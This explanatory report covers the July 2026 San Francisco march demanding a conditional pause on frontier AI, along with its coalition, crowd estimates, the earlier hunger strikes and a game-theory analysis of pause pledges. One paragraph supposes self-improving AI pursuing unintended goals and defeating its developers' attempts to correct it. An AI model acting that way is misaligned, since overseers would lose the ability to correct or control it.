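# The July 2026 Stop the AI Race march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

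## What happened on July 11, 2026?

On Saturday, July 11, 2026, a few hundred people marched through San Francisco between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The campaign group Stop the AI Race organised the march with one demand. "Every major AI lab CEO must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development," the group wrote, "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same." The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), who took part, quoted the demand in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* and admired it for being an actual objective that the companies could conceivably meet, which he considered rare in a protest movement.

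A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary today. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and holding a conversation. Most people use these models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train a model by running an enormous amount of calculation over text and other data. The model's abilities come from this training rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote.

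The organiser of the July march, Michaël Trazzi (2026), announced it in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, where he asked the chief executives to stop if every other major AI company did so, and added "and China" in brackets. This condition is harder to meet the more companies count as major. A major AI company is one that trains frontier models. Almost everyone would include OpenAI under Sam Altman, Anthropic under Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, but people disagree about which others belong on the list. Elon Musk's xAI was a stop on the group's previous march, in March 2026, but not on this one.

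The "AI race" is the rivalry among these labs to train the stronger model first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among the people building AI that the pace may soon require a slowdown, "but no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". The prisoner's dilemma is a standard puzzle from game theory. Suppose two labs would both rather stop together than race together. If only one stops, it loses its position to the other, and the stronger model arrives anyway. So each lab carries on whatever it expects its rival to do, and both end up with an outcome neither wanted. People apply the same reasoning to countries. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports the belief that a pause would hand China an advantage.

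Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that "race" is the right word, because "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". The labs behave as if they were racing, but that doesn't make their situation a race. If the AI they are building might harm whoever gets there first, as the Trojan horse of the title suggests, then each lab has a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do. The marchers' demand doesn't require anyone to accept this argument. It takes the labs' own description of their predicament as given and asks for something that a company that feels trapped in a race could still agree to.

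The march demanded a pause, meaning a halt to training more capable frontier models. Existing models would stay in use. People evidently confuse this with a ban, since the *FAQ* of PauseAI, a campaign group whose banner flew at the march, includes the question "Do you want to ban all AI?" Sloan says explicitly that the march was not a call to outlaw language models. He borrows a point from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that even if development stopped immediately, businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb what already exists.

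The organisers want a halt mainly because they fear that people will lose control of AI. At the March protest, Michaël Trazzi told local reporters, according to Futurism, that AI "that can automate AI research, and that can self improve" could endanger the human race, even to the point of extinction. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human help. Each generation speeds up work on the next, so people have less time to find out what a system does before a stronger one replaces it. A model's tendencies come out of training, so its developers can't simply look up what it will try to do. If it pursues something they didn't intend, and has become better than they are at planning and getting around obstacles, their attempts to correct it may fail. Trazzi pointed out that the heads of the labs themselves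 say the risk is real.

People had reasons to march other than the risk of extinction. *You Should Come to The AI Protest* (Ronak Mehta, 2026), an appeal published ten days before the march, also lists human labour losing all its value, power concentrating in a few hands, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their say over events bit by bit rather than in one catastrophe. Sloan makes a more modest case that the technology is powerful, that no one really understands how it operates, and that it has profound effects on the economy and human psychology that are very hard to plan for. He thinks even people who want to speed up AI would accept these claims, and concludes that the right response is caution measured in years instead of weeks.

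### The route and the day

The plan changed several times. An early event page by Stop The AI Race set the march for June 27, with a route from Anthropic's office at 500 Howard Street south to OpenAI, west to xAI and on to Dolores Park. By July the organisers had moved the start to OpenAI and replaced xAI with Google DeepMind. Somo's *Stop The AI Race March* has the correct date, July 11, but still gives the address as 500 Howard Street, which was in the middle of the final route. Trazzi had also renamed the event "The AI Protest" and scheduled it from noon to 4 p.m., but Mehta told readers it would end at 3 p.m., with speeches at all three companies.

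The crowd gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, south of downtown. *Photos*, Thomas Hunter's (2026) picture report for the local news site Mission Local, shows a giant orange "PAUSE AI" banner below the building's sky bridge and two people with a large blue banner reading "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE". Dozens of people hold signs. On one sign, the holder pleads with AI not to kill them.

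From Mission Bay the marchers carried a wide "STOP THE AI RACE" banner across the Fourth Street Bridge. They walked past Oracle Park during a San Francisco Giants game, and past the office of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Their second stop was Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street, beside the Transbay Transit Center, and they ended at Google's building near the Embarcadero, on the waterfront. The last leg is the least documented. Hunter writes that the protesters went on to Google DeepMind, but the headline above the pictures names only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sloan describes the march as a walk from OpenAI to Anthropic.

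Sloan described the mood as "goofy and polite". The sky was clear, someone had dressed as a robot, and there was a marching band, though he wondered who had paid for it. People walked in the middle of the street. In an earlier post, Mehta had promised a police escort for the whole route, with the officers on overtime, and had stressed that the march was legal and nonviolent. He had also told readers to expect a rougher crowd than Sloan seems to have met, with shouts of "Fuck OpenAI" and "Quit Your Job" and speeches that some of those present would not endorse.

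For those speeches, Trazzi had lined up Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI; David Krueger of the campaign group Evitable; and Will Fithian, a Berkeley professor. All three had been part of the March event. He also hoped to include speakers from other groups in the coalition, which by then had 13 member groups. Sloan's account does not include what anyone said on the platform. The companies did not comment.

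Coverage came mostly from local and specialist outlets. Besides Mission Local, these included the San Francisco Standard, the cryptocurrency and technology site Decrypt, and Trending Topics, a technology site based in Vienna. Berkeley's student newspaper, the Daily Californian, ran a photo essay, which the news aggregator PULSE listed under Mission Local's headline (*Photos*, 2026). The essay's title called the event the nation's first major anti-AI protest. That is hard to reconcile with the group's march on March 21, which Trazzi described at the time as the biggest AI safety protest in US history, according to Futurism. PULSE classed the July march as a trend based on a single article. Before the march, Mehta had tried to reassure nervous readers with his guess that the news cycle would move on immediately.

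### How many people marched

The published figures run from "more than 100" to about 400.

| Who gave the figure | Figure | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trazzi | about 200 | organiser, four days beforehand |
| San Francisco Standard | more than 100 | local newspaper, as other outlets relayed it |
| Decrypt | 200 | technology news site |
| Sloan | "low hundreds" | took part in the march |
| Hunter | "hundreds" | photographed the march |
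| Trending Topics | about 400 | technology news site in Vienna |

Most of these figures are compatible, since "more than 100" sets no upper limit and "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. The main discrepancy is between Decrypt's 200 and Trending Topics' 400.

The source of the 400 figure is unclear. It may be the organisers' own count from the day, which would be useful evidence, although organisers' counts tend to run high. Neither Hunter nor Sloan, who were both there, gives that number. "Low hundreds" could mean 400 but fits 200 or 300 better, and it comes from a sympathetic marcher who thought the crowd was big and had no motive to understate its size.

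Decrypt's figure of 200 also has a weakness. It exactly matches Trazzi's forecast, so it may have come from the announcement rather than a count on the bridge. The march lasted three or four hours with three stops, and people join and leave such marches along the way, so careful counts made at different times could differ considerably.

My best reading of all this would put the crowd somewhere between 200 and 300, with 400 possible at the peak but not established.

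He had forecast about 140 for the March event, so the organisers were at least planning for growth, though two forecasts can't show that turnout grew.

### AI workers and students

Mehta wrote the appeal largely for employees of the companies on the route. Nurses, artists and climate campaigners can ask for a slowdown, Mehta argues, but only an insider can do so while saying "I understand the capabilities; I'm building them." The post then addresses reasons an employee might stay home. Mehta doubts that anyone would lose a job over a background check showing they had attended a protest. Mehta also argues that marching would not be disloyal, because the companies have themselves hinted at a joint halt and employees would be marching for a shared goal. The post acknowledges some risk for anyone recognized by a colleague or on camera, and cites sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code,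 which protect employees' political activity. It also suggests that colleagues agree to go only if enough others do, a conditional commitment like the one the march asks the companies to make.

All this is good evidence that people around the march wanted lab employees there, but not that any came. Sloan mentions none, and he was not one himself. He is an author who writes that he has grappled with the technology for ten years. One commenter on the copy of *You Should Come to The AI Protest* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, was happy to take part because doing so meant endorsing only the one demand, not the values of every group involved. The commenter didn't say where they worked or whether they went.

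There is a similar case that students attended. A Berkeley professor was due to speak and Berkeley's student newspaper published pictures, which shows interest on campus and perhaps means a student photographer was there. It would be surprising if no student and no AI worker had joined a march of a few hundred people on a sunny Saturday, in the city where the labs have their offices and a short train ride from a large university. The accounts don't mention employees taking part, but that is weak evidence either way, because Mehta had assured them that they could "attend without being the story", and anyone who managed that would have left no record.

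## Who organised the march, and who joined it?

Stop the AI Race grew out of a hunger strike that Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025. He asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Marchers in San Francisco asked for nearly the same thing ten months later. In its invitation to the second march, the group called a conditional pause "the main ask" of the London protest.

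### The hunger strikes

Trazzi was following the example of Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on September 1, 2025. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). In April 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade to declare a climate emergency. On the first day of the Anthropic strike, he left a letter with a security guard asking Dario Amodei for a meeting, and said he would continue until Amodei agreed to one. Two weeks later, Anthropic had still not responded publicly.

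Reichstadter asked for much more than Trazzi did. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives through AI development and to put its resources into ending the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Stopping on those terms would be a unilateral pause, which a lab makes whatever its rivals do. SF Standard at one point reports that both men asked for a halt only if other companies stopped too, but Reichstadter's own post of September 3 called on Anthropic to "immediately stop" without that condition. The conditional pledge therefore seems to come from the London strike, which Trazzi began in support of Reichstadter.

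Sources differ slightly on when the fasts began. Trazzi announced his on Friday, September 5. PauseAI reported in its newsletter that month that Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him on Sunday the 7th. The Standard reported that the two men began together, but it also counted six days for Sheremet, which fits the 7th. Trazzi fasted for about six days, stopping on Thursday, September 11, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet was still fasting that Saturday.

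According to the newsletter, Reichstadter announced on September 4 that he was on his third day, which implies that he started on September 2. The Standard dates his post to September 3, which fits a start on September 1. Time zones may explain the difference, since an evening post in California would be dated the next day in London. He was still fasting on day 16, when a contributor to the forum LessWrong interviewed him for *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*. Trazzi fasted for about six days, Sheremet for at least six and Reichstadter for at least sixteen.

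PauseAI told its members that it was not behind the strikes. It said it respected the three men and admitted that it's hard to know which tactics work best. Trazzi was more confident. During the strike he told a sceptic, Mikhail Samin, that it would probably do more good than harm. He makes his full case in a 22-minute documentary, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), where he lists coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and says that DeepMind employees supported the strike internally. Support from employees would matter most to a campaign that wants lab workers on its side, but the only evidence for it here is Trazzi's own account.

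Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, 71, met Reichstadter at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies and came to sit with him outside Anthropic. She worried about extinction, but also about lost jobs, data privacy and the energy that data centres use. Many of the people Trazzi later tried to recruit had a similar mix of concerns.

### The marches in London and San Francisco

By the spring of 2026 campaigners had moved from fasting to marching, beginning in London. On February 28 a crowd marched from OpenAI's office there through King's Cross, stopping at Google and Meta. PauseAI's British branch organised the march with other groups. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported a figure of up to 500, also from organisers.

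The London march was probably bigger than the one in San Francisco in July. Even the lower London figure is slightly above the likely San Francisco turnout of 200 to 300. The two marches could have been about the same size if the London organisers overestimated their crowd and the highest July estimate, 400, is right. London's larger turnout is less impressive given that its population is more than ten times San Francisco's.

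The London marchers wanted chief executives to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation, and the British government to do more to protect citizens. One partner group, Pull the Plug, campaigns against the harm that current AI products do. Another, Assemble, promotes citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on policy. People affected by AI systems gave testimony, and afterwards the marchers held a discussion modelled on a citizens' assembly.

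Three weeks later, on March 21, Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march. Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on which safeguards it needs before training or releasing stronger models, and Trazzi presented the march as a response. The marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI and finished in Dolores Park.

Estimates of the crowd vary by a factor of three or more. The local television report *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) put "dozens" of people outside Anthropic at the start. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred. David Krueger, who spoke that day, gives the most useful figure in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* (2026). He writes that about fifty marchers celebrated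 with him in Dolores Park and that another hundred or so had taken part.

Krueger had an incentive to make the crowd sound big, but his total of about 150 is close to the 140 that Trazzi had forecast and falls within Transformer's range. "Dozens" may fairly describe the gathering outside Anthropic before latecomers arrived. If 150 is about right, turnout grew by at least a third from March to July and may have doubled.

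Krueger thought most of the people there in March believed AI was quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone. He called them the "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" crowd, after the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He was impressed that they came, because they had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, such as PauseAI's. He wasn't sure why they came to this one, but guessed it was because of the timing and branding.

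Transformer described the crowd less flatteringly than he did, but its account is compatible with his. It reported that the marchers were mostly men, nearly all white and very earnest, and that some of their signs needed explaining. On one sign, a marcher demanded a pause from anyone who isn't "consistently candid", a reference to the reason OpenAI's board gave for dismissing Sam Altman in 2023.

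Krueger concluded that virtually everyone who came knew somebody else who was going. The organisers had worked hard to promote the event and hand out flyers, but strangers hardly responded. He compared it to filling a local bar when your band is playing, where posters do little and you rely on friends and friends of friends. Drivers honked in support as the march went by. When it arrived at Dolores Park, hundreds of people were lying about there, far more than had marched. They were watching a man's friends tape him to a tree and cover him in liquids and powders for his birthday. Krueger wanted to know how to get an audience like that to join in.

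The speech he remembered best was by Will Fithian, the Berkeley statistician. Fithian had come straight from his son's birthday party, and he imagined telling the boy years later about the grown-ups who protested so that he could grow up. The speech seems to have moved the crowd, who already believed in the danger, but Krueger had difficulty moving people who didn't.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

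Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco house between 3 and 4 a.m. on April 10, three weeks after the first march in the city. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that he had written online about the existential risks of AI. Within 48 hours police had also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house. They later released the two, who reportedly had no connection to the first man, but continued to investigate.

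The suspect in the firebombing had a slight connection to the protest movement. He had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years in PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, had spoken at the March protest, so the campaign could not dismiss the attack as unrelated to it. In their invitation to the second march, the organisers promised a peaceful event and encouraged people to bring their families and dogs.

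People who followed AI closely quickly condemned the attack. Many others cheered it, some on Instagram under their full legal names, and one asked where to contribute to the attackers' bail. Transformer argues that such violence may be a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before there is a political movement that could give them something to do about it. The article also points out that climate activists warned the public of a threat to human survival for decades, without the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably turned people into attackers.

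The climate comparison is reassuring about the message, but it doesn't show that marching or joining a group would have stopped this man. He had already joined a campaign group's chat server. The cheering for the attack also complicates the case for recruiting more widely, since some of those cheering were people a broader movement would want to reach.

### The July coalition

The original plan for June 27 included xAI, although Stop The AI Race addressed the question in its invitation to Hassabis, Amodei and Altman and did not mention Elon Musk. With Google DeepMind replacing xAI, the marchers would visit the companies of all three people they were asking.

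The larger change was in who the organisers invited. For the March protest, Trazzi had named three groups besides the speakers' own, and by July he counted 13 in all. He passed on a prediction by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants would come "from our conspiracy", a joking name for people who worry about AI risk, and half from groups such as those opposing data centres. Alexander thought this was "basically" how such a protest had to work. The groups agreed to march for a single demand, but several want something different, and some of those want much more.

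**PauseAI** has campaigned for a global pause since May 2023. In September 2025 it announced funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in a widely signed open letter. By then PauseAI had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. It wants governments to sign a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. That same month it removed the word "temporary" from its statement because some readers took it to mean a short pause. PauseAI could welcome a promise from three chief executives as a step towards the treaty, but the treaty would also bind companies that had made no promise.

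**Stop AI** goes further and wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. It argues that nobody should build a system smarter than all of humanity, because nobody could ever have experimental evidence that it would stay safe forever. In a self-description reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, the group also asks the US government to shut down OpenAI and any other company building AGI. Reichstadter said in his day 16 interview that PauseAI would allow superintelligence once people could build it safely, while Stop AI considers it inherently too dangerous ever to build. A two-year pause by all the labs might please many of the July marchers, but it would not meet Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban.

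**QuitGPT** urges people to give up ChatGPT. Its protest outside OpenAI on March 3 drew about three dozen people, angry that the company had replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main supplier of military AI. They chanted against a "robot war" and an "AI surveillance state", and told OpenAI's employees to quit their jobs. The reasons they gave Platformer's reporter for coming included water use, billionaires, the treatment of Anthropic and human extinction. Most of those interviewed used AI regularly, often daily, and several were devoted to Claude, which makes Anthropic an odd target for them. The conditional pledge to pause would not satisfy the protesters' main complaint either, because a pause leaves existing models in use, including by the military.

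Krueger's group, **Evitable**, is named in reply to people who think advanced AI is inevitable, an idea he attacked in his March speech. He also spoke at the QuitGPT protest, where he warned that AI would either kill everybody or take away everybody's power, and said he wanted to form a "broad anti-AI coalition". In his account of the March event, he wanted the chief executives to say they would gladly stop if governments could solve the coordination problem. This is close to the pledge, though it relies on governments to get the companies to stop together.

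**The National Union of Healthcare Workers** has the most immediate grievance. On March 18, three days before the first San Francisco march, 2,400 of its members held a one-day strike at Kaiser Permanente, a hospital and insurance group. The strikers, mental health professionals in northern California and the Central Valley, had worked without a contract since September and wanted to keep patient safeguards they had won in a ten-week strike four years earlier, according to People's World's *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (2026). *25,000 Kaiser healthcare workers carry out one-day strike* (Burleigh and Benson, 2026) reports that contract language to protect workers from AI was a major demand, and that 23,000 registered nurses from another union went on strike in sympathy.

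That one-day strike involved roughly a hundred times as many people as the July march, which shows why the march's organisers would want unions to join them. But the therapists' dispute is about how an employer uses AI in a clinic, and Kaiser could keep using the models it has even if every lab stopped training new ones. People who oppose data centres would gain somewhat more from such a halt, because training frontier models takes a lot of computing, though companies would still need data centres to run existing models for customers.

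The pledge matches the aims of the marchers who worry about extinction fairly well, but those of their allies only loosely. The allies probably came because they distrust the same companies, and they give up nothing by supporting the pledge. Its narrow focus also seems to have drawn in at least one person, Sloan, who writes that he would not have joined a march "organized around the diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". He went because he liked the simplicity of the demand, and he believes a pause would do the world good even if the danger is smaller than the most worried marchers think.

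Lab employees were harder to persuade. The appeal addressed to them before the march answered most of their likely objections, but its author conceded that California's protections for political activity might not help someone with unusual contract terms. He also made an exception for people who could do good only in one particular job and had strong reason to think the employer would reject them for protesting. He argued that if everyone reasoned cautiously, they would all protect their own standing and nobody would be left to say in public what they believed in private. This is a reasonable argument about employees as a group, but it offers little to an employee who suspects that the others will stay at home.

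### One demand or many

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether a mixed crowd like July's is a good idea. Transformer published the fullest discussion of the question in April, between the two San Francisco marches, and favoured a broad coalition.

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that campaigners for AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence unless they ally with people who have their own reasons to fight it. Those people care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy calls these concerns "symptoms" of the same problem that people worried about extinction have been describing. In his view, a few unaccountable investors and executives are trying to concentrate enormous power in their companies. He said that conversations about extinction among rich technologists are "not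 the message that is going to get hundreds of people to show up".

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, previously worked in television and video production. He says his main concern is extinction and describes the everyday complaints about AI as "side roads" to the destination. He wants ordinary people to carry the message into their own communities so that unsafe AI becomes bad for business. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hired him to run public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording.

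Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks that building a popular movement is a mistake. He argues that the causes that draw crowds, such as child safety laws or a halt to data centre construction, don't necessarily make good policy, and that a movement that takes up everybody's concerns may drop the one he thinks should be central, extinction. He also thinks a badly run movement could ruin the AI safety community's two strong assets, the credibility of its experts and vague public support for regulation. He concedes that the insiders are cut off from everyone else and says he has no solution to that.

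Transformer responds to Leicht by citing a poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. It argues that campaigners may therefore need to combine extinction risk with other causes to get any public attention for it. But the same poll could support Leicht, because allies who rank extinction last are the most likely to drop it when legislators offer them concessions on jobs or children.

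The July turnout allows a rough test of McCoy's claim. If 200 to 300 people came and half were from other causes, as Alexander expected, then 100 to 150 came mainly because of catastrophic risk, which is no more than the total in March. That would mean the allies accounted for the growth between the two marches, and McCoy was right about the limits of the extinction message. But nobody surveyed the crowd, so this estimate relies on Alexander's forecast, and Sloan's reasons for going suggest the opposite.

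Leicht worries about what happens to the agenda, and the organisers addressed this in July by letting anyone march but keeping the demand to a single sentence, with no clause on water or jobs to bargain over. Keeping to one demand is easier at a march than in a legislature, where each group can ask for its own clause.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the sign-up page for a walkout on October 20, lists 18 partners, including Stop the AI Race, Evitable, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. The first quotation on the page is from someone who puts the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, so extinction was still a concern in this broader alliance. But by the autumn the slogan had become "Freeze AI Now", without the condition that every other lab should stop too.

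## What would a chief executive be promising?

The organisers have worded their demand in several ways, and the differences would matter to anyone who signed it. The event page for the first San Francisco march, quoted by SFist (2026), asked every chief executive to commit to a pause "if every other lab does the same". Taken literally, this would let any start-up that trains a model block the pause by refusing to join. That week Trazzi gave a narrower condition, that every other major lab in the world "credibly" do the same, and Sloan quotes the July demand in nearly the same words. In July Trazzi also added China, which has several labs and a government that could overrule them.

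In its invitation to the second march, Stop The AI Race also asked Hassabis, Amodei and Altman for something softer, which was to say whether they would pause if every other major AI company did. An executive could truthfully answer "yes" without promising anything, because the answer would only be a prediction. The July demand is for a commitment, which is more useful but harder to give.

### The terms of the promise

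The organisers address chief executives, who can speak for a company but can't always bind it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and Hassabis runs part of Google. A successor could ignore a personal promise more easily than a policy the board had adopted and published. Companies can also change published policies, as Anthropic did when it removed its commitment to pause, so a careful promise would include a notice period for withdrawing it.

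"Every major lab" is harder to define. The invitation named three executives, while a proposal for a pledge among researchers, discussed below, lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each added lab is another that can block the pause. If each lab independently had an 80% chance of joining, all three would join about half the time, but all seven would join only about a fifth of the time. Real labs watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but it is still harder to get every lab on a longer list to join. With a shorter list, a lab that isn't on it can keep training while the others pause.

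"Credibly" presumably means that others must be able to check that a rival has stopped, not just take its word for it. The demand doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. If each lab judges for itself, any lab that doesn't want to pause can find the evidence unconvincing.

The demand also doesn't specify what would start or end the pause. Earlier proposals were more definite about one or the other. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) asked for a six-month halt to training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. That proposal had a clear limit and end, but it came from outsiders, and no lab had promised anything. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies including Amazon, Google and Samsung promised to halt development of their most advanced models if the risks passed certain thresholds. Fortune (2024) pointed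 out that the agreement had no legal weight, left the thresholds undefined, and did not cover competitors who had stayed away.

These points make a short checklist for any company's statement about pausing.

| Question | A firm answer | A weak answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the promise? | The company, in a published policy with a notice period | An executive, giving a personal view |
| Is it a promise? | "We will pause if" | "We expect", "we would prefer" |
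| Which other labs must stop? | A list, or a measurable cut-off | "Everyone" |
| What proof is enough? | Named evidence and a named judge | "Verifiable", with the lab as its own judge |
| What starts the pause? | A date, or a final signature | "When the others stop" |
| What ends it? | A date, a test, or a body with the power to decide | No answer |

The campaign's sentence answers the first two questions well and leaves the other four to the companies. That's reasonable for a banner, but a chief executive could agree to the sentence word for word and still have to work out most of the commitment.

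The organisers care most about the second question. Trazzi says that "expects" from a chief executive isn't actually committing. His complaint fits the Anthropic Institute's statement, which Sloan quotes, that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" under certain conditions. Someone who wrongly predicts their own conduct has made a mistake but hasn't broken a promise that other people can hold against them. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* goes further, calling such vagueness deliberate and warning readers not to count it as a win. A more innocent explanation is that a company can hardly promise to act on a condition whose terms nobody has settled. But it could still write "we will pause if" and set out the terms it would accept.

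### Two labs and four outcomes

An example with two labs, A and B, shows why the condition is there. Each outcome has a score for how good it is for each lab, with A's score first. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | B races | B pauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A races | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A pauses | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paused.

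If A pauses unilaterally, B's best response is to keep going, and A ends up with 0, the worst result available to it on these scores. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky suggested such a pause in July, when lab employees and executives asked Washington for help in slowing down. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that the public debate has mostly got stuck at this point, with people falsely claiming that a pause has to be unilateral.

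Now suppose A promises to pause for as long as B pauses and to resume training as soon as B does, and that A always sees at once what B is doing. If B races, A races too and gets 2, the same as it would have had without the promise. If B pauses, A gets 3. B can no longer get 4 by training while A pauses, so it has to choose between 2 and 3 and does better by pausing. Against a rival that races, or one that makes the same conditional promise, A's promise never leaves it worse off than racing would. A could do better by racing only if B had promised to pause whatever A did, and B would be foolish to offer that to a lab willing to take advantage of it.

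This result depends on A seeing everything. Suppose instead that both labs have paused and B is thinking of training a model in secret. A catches B with probability *p* and goes back to racing, which leaves B with 2. If A misses it, B gets 4. On average, cheating gives B

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*,

while honesty gives it 3. Honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*p*, which means when *p* is at least one half. If A has only a one in four chance of noticing, cheating is worth 3.5 to B and the pause won't hold. At three in four it is worth 2.5, and B has no reason to try.

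Even then, the honest lab is taking a risk. If B cheats anyway, A gets 2 when it finds out and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 2*p*. With *p* at one half, that comes to 1, or half of what A would have had by racing. If *q* is the probability that B is honest, pausing beats racing for A when 3*q* + 2*p*(1 − *q*) is more than 2. In this example, better checks can make up for a lack of trust. If A catches half of all cheating, *q* must be more than one half, but if A catches nine cases in ten, *q* only has to be more than one sixth.

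The figure of one half depends on the scores. If racing alone were worth 10, A would have to catch seven cheats in eight. If it were worth only 2.5, because the winner of the race is in as much danger from its own model as everybody else, a lab that cheated would be worse off even if nobody was looking. Grace's doubt about the word "race" amounts to giving racing alone a low score like this. Much of the disagreement about whether labs could keep to a pause is about how high the labs think this score is.

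The arithmetic also favors a promise over an expectation. If B loses one further point, in customers, staff or goodwill, when A catches it breaking a clear public promise, then cheating is worth 4 − 3*p*, and the pause holds once *p* reaches one third. A company that had said only "we expect" could explain that its expectations had changed, and would probably lose less.

### Who stops first?

Suppose labs A and B have each promised to pause if the other does. They would keep their promises if both paused, but also if both continued racing, since neither condition would have been met. The promises alone would therefore not make either lab pause.

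If there are seven labs and six make the promise but the seventh refuses, the condition fails for all of them. The six then have no obligation to stop, and on the scores above they will all race.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the campaign calls "a pause is impossible" a self-fulfilling belief. This is accurate once both labs have made the conditional pledge, because each will then race if it expects the other to, and if both expect a race, there will be one. It is too simple for labs that have promised nothing, because each does better by racing whatever it believes about the other.

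One remedy is a small change in the wording. A LessWrong commenter on Mehta's appeal preferred to read the demand as "self-ratifying", meaning that each lab promises to stop developing more powerful AI once every major lab has committed to this same policy. On that reading, "does the same" means signing, and the last signature starts the pause, so no lab has to wait for another to stop. The reading doesn't help if a lab refuses to sign, and it makes the last signature a much bigger decision than the first.

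Setting a date would serve much the same purpose. The labs could agree to stop on March 1 if everyone on the list had signed by February 1. A convener, such as a government or a trusted institute, would also help by collecting the signatures privately and publishing them only when the list was complete. No executive would then have to be the only one on record as willing to stop.

The labs could also go ahead without every lab's signature. A lab that refused to sign could then no longer block the pause, but it could keep racing alone, which might be tolerable for a while if it were far enough behind. A commenter on the researchers' proposal used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which the commenter considered less trustworthy, were two to five months behind the leaders in the spring of 2026. On that estimate, the leaders could pause for a couple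 of months without losing first place, but they would need xAI's help to pause for a year.

The researchers' proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, appeared on LessWrong in May 2026 and applies the threshold to employees instead of companies. Each signer would agree to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier lab signed too. The proposal leaves both numbers open and would start with a survey of which version, if any, researchers would accept. Walking away could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, joining an unauthorised walkout, or coming to work but working only on safety. The idea came from a moratorium in synthetic biology, where researchers voluntarily gave up work they had pioneered on "mirror life" because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

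The mechanism deals well with the fear of going first. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the website would keep the names secret unless every lab reached the threshold. Until then it would show only running totals, such as 27 people at one lab and 98 at another, without showing which lab was which, so everyone could see how close the labs were to the threshold.

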